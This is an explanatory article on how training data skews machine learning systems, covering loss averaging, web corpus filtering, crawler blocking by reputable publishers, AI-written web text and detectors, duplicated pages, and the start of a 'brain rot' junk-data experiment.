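# How training data biases machine learning systems: missing expertise, spam, stereotypes and human judgement

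## How a model learns from data and what bias means

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a system that decides who should get a loan, a developer collects records of past borrowers and runs a program that looks for a pattern linking each person's details to whether they repaid. The resulting model applies that pattern to new applicants. Bias is a systematic error or skew in the system's output that favours or harms a group, a view or a kind of source. Some bias comes from the way people design and use the system. Much of it comes from the training set, the examples from which the model learns. If the records cover few borrowers from some group, or misstate what they repaid, the model's decisions about later applicants will reflect that fault.

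Classifiers and language models are the two kinds of system that matter most for this subject. A classifier sorts cases into categories, for example loan applications into good and bad risks, or medical scans into healthy and diseased. A language model produces text, which it learns to do mainly from web pages.

### What a classifier minimises

A classifier learns from pairs. Each pair has an input, such as the details on a loan form, and a label, the answer attached to that example, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". During training the program compares the model's prediction for each example with the label, and a formula called the loss function turns the mismatch into a number, small for a good prediction and large for a bad one. The program then adjusts the model so as to lower the average:

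average loss = (1/n) × (loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n)

The developer wants to lower the expected loss on everyone the system will be used on. Nobody has that data, so the developer lowers the average loss on the training set instead. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, treats this substitution, known as empirical risk minimisation, as a core idea of statistical learning theory.

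Every example carries the same weight in the average, so a group counts in proportion to its share of the examples. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 examples come from group A and 50 from group B. A change to the model that lowers A's average loss by 0.01 and raises B's by 0.18 still looks like an improvement:

−(0.95 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.18) = −0.0005

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, derive the general form of this for software that marks school science answers. In their data, high-scoring answers by pupils still learning English made up about 3.76% of those pupils' answers and less than 1% of all answers. The software therefore learned what a high-scoring answer looks like almost entirely from fluent speakers. This kind of imbalance causes problems for a small group when good answers, symptoms or credit histories look different in that group than in the majority. If the same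 pattern holds for everyone, the imbalance does no harm, because the model can learn the pattern from the majority.

### What a language model minimises

A language model needs no separate labels in its main stage of training, because it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), which is already in the text. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero if that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to minimize the average loss over the whole collection of text.

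*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives the best possible answer to that problem as a ratio of two counts: how often a string of text occurs with a given token after it, divided by how often the string occurs at all. The objective therefore rewards a model for matching the split in the text, whatever that split is. Suppose the words "the nurse said that" appear 100 times in a collection, followed by "she" 80 times and by "he" 20 times. A model that gives "she" a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50 on these passages (with natural logarithms). An even-handed 0.5 gives a higher loss, 0.69, and so does an exaggerated 0.95, at 0.64.

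The counts measure how many passages contain a claim, not whether it is true or how many people believe it, so a claim copied onto a thousand pages counts a thousand times. *PretrainRL* describes the uneven frequency of facts in training text as a primary source of hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models are known for.

Real models only approximate the ratio. Most long strings occur in the training text once or never, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that matching the distribution of the text exactly would take a prohibitively large amount of training data. A model's output can therefore be more or less skewed than its training text.

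### The path of the data, and where people choose

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, the next-token prediction just described. Post-training then uses chosen examples and ratings to shape how the model answers.

The usual raw material for pretraining is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a foundation of the same name collects automatically about once a month. Its November 2026 release contains 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. A large collection of text taken from web pages is called a web corpus. Few developers publish how they process Common Crawl, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of web documents left after each step.

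| Step | Documents left | What people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Text from 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion | The releases, and a cut-off at the end of 2024 |
| Filtering by rules | 38.8 billion | Blocklists for spam and adult sites; limits on length, symbols and repetition; English only |
| Removal of duplicates | 9.7 billion | How alike two pages must be to count as copies |
| Final training mix | 3.15 billion | The share of each topic, and which quality scores to drop or repeat |

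About one document in eighty survived. That figure overstates the loss of content, since many of the discarded documents were repeat captures of the same page, but the filtering rules alone removed 84.6% of the pool before duplicates were removed. The quality scores in the last row came from a quality filter, a small model that rates pages by how closely they resemble examples its makers picked. In the finished mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, web pages from Common Crawl supplied 76.1%, academic documents 13.6%, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together 0.04%.

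Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts it at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than a hundredth of the pretraining text. Post-training has more influence than its size suggests, because it determines which of the many ways of continuing a text the model will use when someone asks it a question. At this stage, many developers rely on raters, people paid or asked to label examples or compare a model's answers. Developers often train a reward model on those comparisons to score further answers automatically.

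Building a classifier takes fewer steps but involves as many choices. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, illustrate them with an imaginary loan system. The team could collect records of everyone in a state, of past applicants or of people with credit cards. It has to choose which details to record and which of them to use as the label. It may merge "cardiologist" and "surgeon" into "physician". Once the model produces a score between 0 and 1, someone has to decide what score qualifies an applicant for a loan.

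Some vendors have sold products of this sort as "cognitive systems", an industry name for systems that learn from large volumes of mixed data, such as documents, images and records. Even very large datasets depend on human choices. For example, all 252.6 billion documents in the Olmo 3 pool went through rules that people had written. With ten times as many examples of everything, a model has more examples of a small group to learn from, but because the loss is an average, the group's share of it stays the same.

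### Statistical bias, social bias and random error

A bathroom scale that shows two kilograms too much every morning is biased. A scale that is sometimes two kilograms over and sometimes two under has random error, and the average of many weighings will be about right. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction between bias, which distorts a result systematically, and random error, which balances out on average. More data of the same kind reduces random error but not bias.

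Data about people can be objectionable even when they are accurate, so *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) separates two meanings of "biased data". Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the training set and the world as it is. Sampling can cause it. For example, a lender knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them, so its repayment records leave out everyone it turned away. Measurement can also cause it, as when credit files omit the informal loans that immigrant communities have often relied on. Social bias is present when the data are representative and accurate but record unjust arrangements.

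Housing data can contain social bias without statistical bias. Redlining, the refusal of mortgages to residents of Black neighbourhoods in American cities, changed where people live. Even a complete and correct register of addresses would therefore contain social bias, in the terms of *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021). A register would contain statistical bias as well only if it covered some groups worse than others.

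People disagree about whether to call an accurate reflection of an unequal world biased. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, an early version of Suresh and Guttag's framework (2019), gives the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Results that were 5% women would have been accurate, but Google changed its search to show more women.

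*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) argues for keeping corrections of this kind out of the model. The model should describe existing inequality accurately, so that people can see how far the world falls short, and the decision-maker should apply a rule that compensates for it. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) argues that whether to correct a model depends on its use. A model that forecasts which loans a prejudiced bank will grant should reproduce the prejudice, but a model that advises the bank on whom to lend to should not.

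There is a good case for leaving a model uncorrected when a person uses its output to make a separate decision. A loan officer can treat a score as one piece of evidence and adjust for what it leaves out. But image results and a chatbot's description of a typical engineer go directly to the user, with no later step where someone could correct them.

Part of the disagreement is about why groups differ. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) connects rival definitions of fairness to rival explanations of disparities. People who attribute a disparity to personal choices will want to compare individuals on their unadjusted records, while people who attribute it to unjust structures will want equal outcomes across groups. The correct explanation cannot be determined from a dataset alone. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the type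 of bias a dataset contains may depend on moral assumptions and on beliefs about how the data came about.

### The true positive rate gap

A common measure of bias in classifiers is the true positive rate gap, the difference between two groups in the share of truly positive cases that the system recognises. Suppose 400 applicants from group A would repay a loan and the system approves 360 of them, a true positive rate of 90%. In group B, 50 would repay and the system approves 35 of them, a rate of 70%. The gap is 20 percentage points, but it does not show in the combined rate of 88% (395 of 450). Suresh and Guttag list equal true positive rates among the formal definitions of fairness, under the name "equality of opportunity", and credit the idea to a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues.

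The measure counts false negatives, the deserving applicants who are turned away, but not false positives, which are the more serious harm in some settings. Suresh and Guttag observe that with software that predicts crime, police may care most about not missing anyone dangerous, while residents may care most about not being wrongly marked as dangerous.

It also assumes the labels are correct. If past managers underrated women, a hiring model that matches their ratings perfectly has a gap of zero. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* reports experiments with labels distorted this way, in which only criteria that did not use the label, such as equal approval rates across groups, could limit the bias.

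### Seven sources of bias

Suresh and Guttag's list is the common starting point for sorting these problems. It arranges seven sources by the stage at which each arises.

| Source | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Accurate data reflect a world whose patterns do harm | Numerical representations of words, learned from text, place "nurse" near words for women |
| Representation | The sample has too few examples of part of the population | About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, come from the United States and 1% from China |
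| Measurement | A recorded quantity is a poor or uneven substitute for the thing of interest | Arrests stand in for crime, though police watch some communities more closely |
| Aggregation | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | Lyrics by a local rapper, quoted in posts by young people in Chicago, look like aggression to a general-purpose tool |
| Learning | A choice about training widens differences in performance | Compressing a model preserves frequent features at the expense of rare ones |
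| Evaluation | The test data do not resemble the people the system will serve | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks |
| Deployment | People use the system for something other than its intended purpose | Courts use a score for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

The categories overlap, and one system can have several of these biases at once. Suresh and Guttag keep them apart because a fix for one may not work for another, which they illustrate with two imaginary colleagues at a hospital. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. The other builds a model to rate applicants for laboratory jobs, using scores that people gave to earlier candidates, and finds that it seldom recommends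 women. He also adds more examples of women, but the model does not improve, because the new examples have the same kind of human scores as the old ones.

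## Why expert sources go missing from web training data

Expert writing can be missing from a web corpus even before developers filter it. Common Crawl collects pages with a crawler, a program that fetches a page and follows its links. The crawler does not pay, sign in or go where a site's owner has asked it not to. Much writing by journalists, doctors, scientists and other specialists is behind one of these barriers. Promotional pages are seldom restricted in these ways because their owners want as many readers as possible.

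Coverage of the open web is uneven too. For *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, who said it was "absolutely not true" that Common Crawl contains the entire web. The crawler prioritises domains that many other sites link to, and the collection leans heavily towards English. A small medical society whose site has few incoming links may therefore get little coverage, even if the site is open to everyone.

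### How expert writing stays out

A paywall usually works on the publisher's server, which sends the full article only to subscribers. A crawler gets the headline and perhaps an opening paragraph, so only that fragment can enter the corpus. Some publishers instead send everyone the whole text and hide it in the browser, so a crawler can still copy it.

Login pages also block crawlers from material that is free to read. Reddit, a discussion site with many specialist forums, announced a shift to "a logged-in experience" in October 2026, according to a TechCrunch headline listed in Owen's *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content* (2026). Crawlers will be unable to reach any discussions that Reddit hides from visitors without an account.

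A site's owner can publish a plain text file called robots.txt, which lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should leave alone. Two lines are enough to tell GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, or CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, to stay off the whole site. The file works only if whoever runs the crawler chooses to comply. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied. However, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity has used undeclared crawlers to get around the file.

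Some publishers sell access to one AI company and refuse most others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, the Washington Post, Bild and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others. The Journal's parent company, News Corp, has a licensing deal with OpenAI worth more than $250 million, but a deal like that doesn't add any articles to an open web corpus.

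Finally, much expert knowledge is not on the web at all. Hospitals keep case notes confidential, manufacturers keep repair procedures in internal manuals, and experienced nurses know things they have never written down. Nobody can measure these gaps by surveying websites, and no change to crawling rules would close them.

### Which outlets block crawlers

Researchers have measured crawler restrictions most closely for news, because outside ratings of outlets' accuracy already exist. These ratings separate outlets that check their claims from those that do not, but they are only a rough guide to expertise, since a high-rated local paper may employ no specialists.

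Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined the million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot. The rate was 25.2% among the top thousand. By subject, it was 4.0% for shopping sites, 9.0% for education sites and more than 14% for sites about news and politics.

Their best-known figures come from a much smaller group of 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, whose staff assess outlets by hand. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. Blocking also varied by political leaning, from 58.0% of neutral outlets to 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

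Since the same organisation supplied both ratings, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used a measure that does not depend on its judgement. They took about 15,200 domains that an earlier study had placed on a political scale by which party's registered voters shared their links on Twitter. Among domains with a balanced audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those with a strongly Democratic audience and 7.0% with a strongly Republican one. The gap is recent. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, 2.6% of balanced domains and 3.0% of one-sided ones blocked CCBot.

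Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. As of May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites blocked at least one of 63 AI crawlers. These percentages exclude sites without a robots.txt file, which are more common among misinformation sites. Among all working sites, the rates were 57.8% (1,908 of 3,299) and 6.7% (45 of 672). In September 2023, the rate for reputable sites was 23%.

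This confirmation is less independent than it looks, because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also relied on Media Bias/Fact Check, which mainly covers English-language outlets. But they also tested whether popularity could explain the difference. The two groups were similar among roughly the 10,000 most popular sites but diverged further down the ranking, so popularity cannot fully explain the difference.

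A site can also block a crawler by returning an error when the crawler identifies itself, whatever the site's robots.txt file contains. When the researchers sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked them. Under an older Anthropic name, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. Comparisons based on robots.txt alone therefore overstate how open misinformation sites are to at least some crawlers.

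### What the blocks do to the mix of pages

Take 1,000 pages from outlets with a high rating for factual reporting and 1,000 from outlets with a low one. If a crawler obeys blocks at the rates Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found, it can collect 446 of the first and 963 of the second. The low-rated share rises from 50% to 68%:

963 / (446 + 963) = 0.68

The even starting split is only for convenience, because blocking at these rates multiplies the ratio of low-rated to high-rated pages by about 2.2 for any starting mix. A collection that started with 10% of its pages from low-rated outlets would end up with about 19%.

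The calculation assumes that outlets that block GPTBot publish as many pages as those that do not. It also uses GPTBot's blocking rates, although open corpora depend on CCBot. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues report that 48.3% of reputable sites and 3.1% of misinformation sites blocked CCBot in May 2025, and using those rates changes the result from 68% to 65%. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the developer has no older copies of the blocked pages and that nobody has republished them elsewhere.

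When Common Crawl finds that a website has blocked it, it stops collecting the blocked pages but normally keeps the copies it already has. In one educational corpus, more than 20% of the tokens gathered before 2024 came from domains that had blocked Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025. Developers who use the older captures still have that text, so at first they lose mostly recent material.

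The change in real corpora is harder to interpret. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a cleaned English corpus made from Common Crawl. The share of tokens from sources with a high factual rating fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while "hyperpartisan" right-wing content rose from 19.3% to 24.8% and hyperpartisan left-wing content from 18.9% to 22.4%. These percentages cannot all have the same denominator. If they were shares of the whole corpus, nearly half of a general collection of English web pages would be hyperpartisan. The partisan figures are probably shares of a smaller set of classified sources, which the paper does not define.

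On the Twitter-based scale, the hyperpartisan share rose less, from 27.7% to 31.0%. The share rose on both measures, but the size of the increase is uncertain, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that crawler restrictions caused it.

They also looked for a decline in educational quality but found an increase. They scored 10,000 snippets from each FineWeb release since 2015 with the quality filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a subset of pages that resemble teaching material. The share of tokens that passed averaged 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% from 2022 on. This is good evidence against a general collapse in quality, but weaker evidence about expertise, because a clear explanation by an amateur can pass the filter. The later period also begins more than a year before most sites started blocking AI crawlers.

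A more direct test is to train models with and without the blocked pages. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained one small model on FineWeb-Edu and another on the same corpus minus every site that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which left 8% fewer tokens. Obeying the blocks did not lower the average score on ten standard tests, which was 42.5% for the model trained on the full corpus and 42.8% for the other. Removing a further 1,158 news publishers gave an average of 42.6%.

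Text from blocked sites can remain in a corpus because other sites republish it. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with a New York Times page. These documents made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% of the corpus without the blocked sites. About three quarters of the overlap remained, and many of the remaining matches were reprints.

However, the models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Both scored 32.0% on MMLU, a four-choice exam in academic subjects on which guessing yields 25%. With scores this close to chance, the test could not reveal a large loss of expert knowledge. But the model trained without blocked sites did worse on questions about facts from tables and lists, and on questions containing deliberately altered claims.

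### How far the restrictions had spread by 2026

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the first large audit of crawling restrictions, examined 14,000 domains that supply three popular corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The share of the corpora's tokens from sites that fully blocked at least one major AI or archiving crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%. Longpre and colleagues forecast a further rise of 2 to 4 percentage points across the full corpora by April 2025. The 8% that Fan and colleagues removed in January 2025 fits that forecast, although it comes from a different corpus.

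More recent counts differ widely depending on which sites they cover. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular sites. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a running count by the news industry's technical standards body, covers about 500 publishers. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, surveyed 3.4 million sites, most of them obscure, in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic.

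| Count | Sites | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, September 2025 | The million most visited | 10.6% block GPTBot, 9.5% block CCBot |
| AnswerIndex, November 2026 | 6,368 of the top 10,000, those with a readable robots.txt | 16.8% block GPTBot, 17.8% block CCBot |
| IPTC, running count | About 500 publishers | 38.1% block GPTBot, 41.3% block CCBot, 50.9% block no AI crawler |
| Lawenda, October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five countries | 0.70% (Germany) to 3.82% (Czech Republic) opt out of AI training in any form |

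The samples are too different to show a trend from 2025 to 2026, but they do show that prominent sites and professional publishers opt out far more often than ordinary sites. In the five countries that Lawenda studied, sites on a popularity list opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unlisted ones. AnswerIndex's figure may be too low because it leaves out 715 sites that refused requests for their robots.txt file. AnswerIndex originally counted these sites as blocking GPTBot, which gave a figure of 25.2%, but later dropped them because the web standard treats an unavailable file as permission.

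The strictest publishers now refuse all crawlers except those on an approved list, instead of listing the ones to block. Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, made this change in May 2026 and has approved more than 60 crawlers. According to Deck, about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers now refuse all crawlers by default.

Many opt-outs come from default settings chosen by website platforms and hosting companies, not from site owners. Lawenda found that these defaults accounted for 78% of opt-outs on the Czech list and 15% on the list with the lowest share of the five. Most of the Czech default opt-outs came from Shoptet, an online shop platform that declares "no AI training" unless the shopkeeper changes the setting. Shop pages are hardly expert writing, so excluding them could offset some of the skew against news. But Shoptet's signal does not block crawlers,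 so the shops still enter Common Crawl, and it is up to each developer to remove them.

Corpora made from Common Crawl are also unreliable for measuring what is missing. Lawenda drew a random sample from the full register of Slovak domains and found that 4.30% of the reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the list derived from Common Crawl. That list misses about a third of the opt-outs, mainly because sites that block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, rarely appear on it.

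Opting out of AI training is about to become simpler. Publishers currently have to keep adding new crawlers to their robots.txt files, but in late October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a single rule that refuses training by all four. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposes writing the rule as an ordinary robots.txt entry that names a purpose instead of a crawler. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that the proposal is not an official internet standard, although adoption by four such large companies could make it one in practice. As of the end of October, only Anthropic had implemented it.

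Platforms will probably determine whether the new rule widens or narrows the gap between careful and careless publishers. In Lawenda's data, opt-outs that were on by default covered 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while those that owners had to switch on covered at most 2.1%. If platforms leave the new rule to individual owners, the publishers who already block crawlers are the most likely to use it.

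### What developers get by paying

A company can regain access to a publisher's text by buying a licence. The outlets that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found open only to OpenAI are all newspapers published in English, German or French. Deals like these do little for people who speak other languages or who need engineering or medicine more than news. An exception in a robots.txt file also doesn't show what the buyer may do with the articles, since some crawlers fetch pages for search or to answer a user's question.

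Those uses make up for some of the missing text. A chatbot that can search the web may read an article when someone asks about it, even if the article was never in its training set. Sites are more willing to allow this than training. AnswerIndex found that 6.7% blocked OpenAI's search crawler, compared with 16.8% for its training crawler, GPTBot. The chatbot still has to find the article, and a paywall restricts it as it would any other visitor without a subscription.

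The best available evidence on how much blocked expert text helps a model comes from medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites without blocks and continued its training on another 100 billion. In one version, they restored pages from blocked medical sites in their natural proportion. That version scored 63.0% on questions drawn from biomedical research papers, compared with 61.4% without the added pages, and 46.9% on public health and science claims, compared with 44.5%. Versions without the medical pages differed from each other by at most about one point, so the gains are probably real but small. In an earlier trial with at most a sixteenth as much prior training, adding the medical pages did not improve the score on the research-paper questions.

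Restoring blocked news, mathematics or science pages gave no consistent benefit. News stories get reprinted widely, while a detailed medical explanation may have fewer substitutes. This suggests that, at least for answering factual questions, a developer with a limited budget would gain more from buying specialist medical text than another newspaper archive. However, this evidence comes from a single study of a small model, and the study added pages that publishers had blocked rather than text that a developer had bought.

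Developers also pay people to write new training material. Baack describes workers writing ideal question-and-answer pairs for post-training, and developers now recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers for this kind of work. A specialist might explain how to investigate certain symptoms, or write a hard problem and a guide to marking the answers. Unlike licensing, this work can capture knowledge that nobody has published.

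Companies pay experts to write material for post-training, but this material cannot match the web for breadth, because post-training uses far less text than pretraining and experts' time is expensive. Companies publish little about what they commission, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a model's skill in law or medicine comes from it. Commercial demand probably directs most of the spending to English and to fields with paying customers.

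Free sources of expert writing remain important for that reason. The developers of Olmo 3, for example, added academic documents separately from the Common Crawl pages. But smaller languages have fewer papers and newspapers to use as alternatives. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open Swiss language model, reports that excluding sites that had opted out removed more text in English than in other languages. English can absorb such losses more easily. A Slovak medical site that closes to crawlers may have no equivalent in Slovak, and a model would then have to rely on what it learned in other languages.

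## What spam, copied pages and machine-written text do to a model

A crawler that cannot get past a medical journal's paywall can still collect advertisements and recycled articles on the same subject. Much of that material is junk text, such as spam, clickbait and copied pages, published to draw attention or traffic rather than to inform. Developers filter out a lot of it before training, but some gets through.

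Junk text can harm a model in two ways. It can weaken abilities such as reasoning or keeping track of a long document. It can also leave those abilities intact but skew the model's answers on a subject, for example by teaching it to repeat sales claims about dietary supplements as fact. Most standard tests measure abilities, such as mathematics, so they are poor at detecting skewed answers.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of junk on the web, because it depends on what counts as junk. Copies are certainly common, and made up about three quarters of the Olmo 3 documents that had passed the filtering rules, if repeat captures of the same page are included. Researchers have better figures for text that AI systems wrote or edited. Such text is not always junk, since a town council may use a chatbot to tidy up useful advice, but spammers can also use AI to fill a site with new articles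 at almost no cost.

### How much of the web AI writes

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) covers 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl releases. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Any crawl contains many pages that are older than chatbots, so Pew also looked at pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found signs of AI in 35% of them. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and Pew warns that dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

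Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, reached a similar figure from a different archive. They sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by the end of that period. The two results are not fully independent, because both teams used detectors from the company Pangram.

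A third estimate is much higher. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases and corrected the results for the detectors' errors. They estimate that 24% of all pages with enough text to analyse, and 32.8% of the English-only ones, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The English figure is about three times Pew's.

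Missed AI text explains only a small part of that gap. If a detector's error rates are known, the standard correction is:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Pew's detector, Open Pangram, flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, and Visokay and colleagues found that it caught 72% of AI-written English text in a standard benchmark. With those rates, Pew's 10% becomes about 13%:

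(0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01) = 0.13

Other differences in method must explain most of the rest. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which excluded 42% of Common Crawl's captures. They also seem to have run the same detector at a more sensitive setting, since it flagged 4.5% of their English-only pages from before 2022. The share of AI text in a web corpus is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three.

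The estimates agree more closely on where AI text appears. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites, while Pew found about 10% and 1%. AI text is also more common on obscure sites, appearing on 27.5% of pages in the group of sites with the fewest important links and 11.6% in the best-connected group. A developer who favours well-connected sites will therefore collect less of it, but will also lose small sites that people wrote themselves.

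### What AI-text detectors get wrong

Detectors look for wording that is more common in AI writing than in human writing, but these patterns are less reliable on some kinds of page. When Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram on pages from before 2022, almost all of them written by people, it flagged 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language as AI-written. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. Anyone who cleaned a corpus with this detector would discard more than a quarter of human-written bilingual pages.

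In other languages the detector had the opposite problem, catching only 36% of the AI-written text in a multilingual benchmark. Pangram's newer commercial detector caught 71% of the same texts and flagged just 2 of 20,100 older pages. But developers pay for it by the word, which would be expensive for billions of pages.

AI writing is even harder to detect in short texts. Dolezal and colleagues tested Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable a text is to a language model. On texts of one to ten words, it caught 61.6% of AI writing but also flagged 35% of human writing as AI. In the same tests, Pangram's commercial detector made no errors on texts of more than 50 words, but the tests used only 20 AI texts and 20 human texts for each range of lengths.

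Researchers who know a detector's error rates can correct an average over thousands of pages, but not the verdict on a single page. Agreement between detectors can also be misleading. Pew found that two versions of Pangram agreed on 96% of pages, but most of those pages were plainly written by humans. On a scale that adjusts for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, the two versions scored 0.61.

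Dolezal and colleagues also found that pages with AI text were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were, and that their average score for positive sentiment was more than twice as high. They did not find that factual errors rose with the share of AI text, although about three quarters of the Americans they surveyed believed this was happening. Human fact-checkers verified the claims, but the comparison used only 33 monthly samples, so it could have missed a modest change. For a model trained on these pages, a narrower range of ideas and a more cheerful tone are better-supported risks than more factual errors.

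The similarity may come partly from the jobs people give chatbots. If shops use them to write product descriptions and few people use them for angry letters, AI-written pages will be cheerful and alike whatever the chatbot's default style is.

### Why copies matter

Because a language model learns how often claims appear, copies can outweigh better evidence. Suppose 99 pages repeat, word for word, a company's claim that its supplement cures insomnia, and one page reports an independent trial that found the supplement does not work. A model that exactly matches how often each claim appears in these pages will give the company's claim a probability of 0.99.

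If the developer removes duplicates, one page on each side remains and the probability falls to 0.5. This is much lower, but still too high if the trial was sound, because removing duplicates makes each distinct text count once, regardless of the evidence behind it. If the shops had reworded the claim, which chatbots make easy, and 20 versions had passed as different texts, the probability would be 20/21, or about 0.95.

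A real model has more information than this, because it can learn that medical journals and product pages describe supplements differently. The wording of a question can then determine which kind of page the model's answer resembles.

Some well-known corpora keep copies by design. According to *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), FineWeb-Edu keeps duplicates from different Common Crawl releases. A page that stays online for years can therefore appear in the corpus many more times than one that disappears after a month.

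Copies can also make a model less capable, because they take the place of new pages in its training. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* by training models of 34 million to 344 million parameters. They used documents that appeared once for 90% of each training run and repeated documents for the other 10%, and varied the number of repeats.

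Repeated documents did the most damage when they appeared a moderate number of times. For the largest model, the worst case was about 155 repeats, which left it no better than a model trained without repetition using 67% of the computing power. Repeating a large set of documents a few times did less harm, as did repeating a tiny set thousands of times. Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that the damage peaks in between because of a trade-off between memorising the repeated documents and learning patterns that apply elsewhere. The 67% was estimated from a curve fitted to only six training runs, and commercial models are far larger than those tested.

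### The "brain rot" experiment

The most widely discussed test of junk text is *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave four finished models extra pretraining on posts from Twitter, now called X. The models were Meta's Llama3 8B and three of Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

The researchers defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had no likes, replies or shares. Under the content definition, the model GPT-4o-mini marked clickbait, conspiracy theories and empty boasting as junk. Its choices matched those of three human annotators 76% of the time.

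Each junk set and each control set contained about 1.22 million tokens. The models trained on the posts three times and then had a short course of instruction tuning, which is post-training on example requests and answers. Because the control models had the same amount of text and the same training, any difference between the groups should come from the kind of post.

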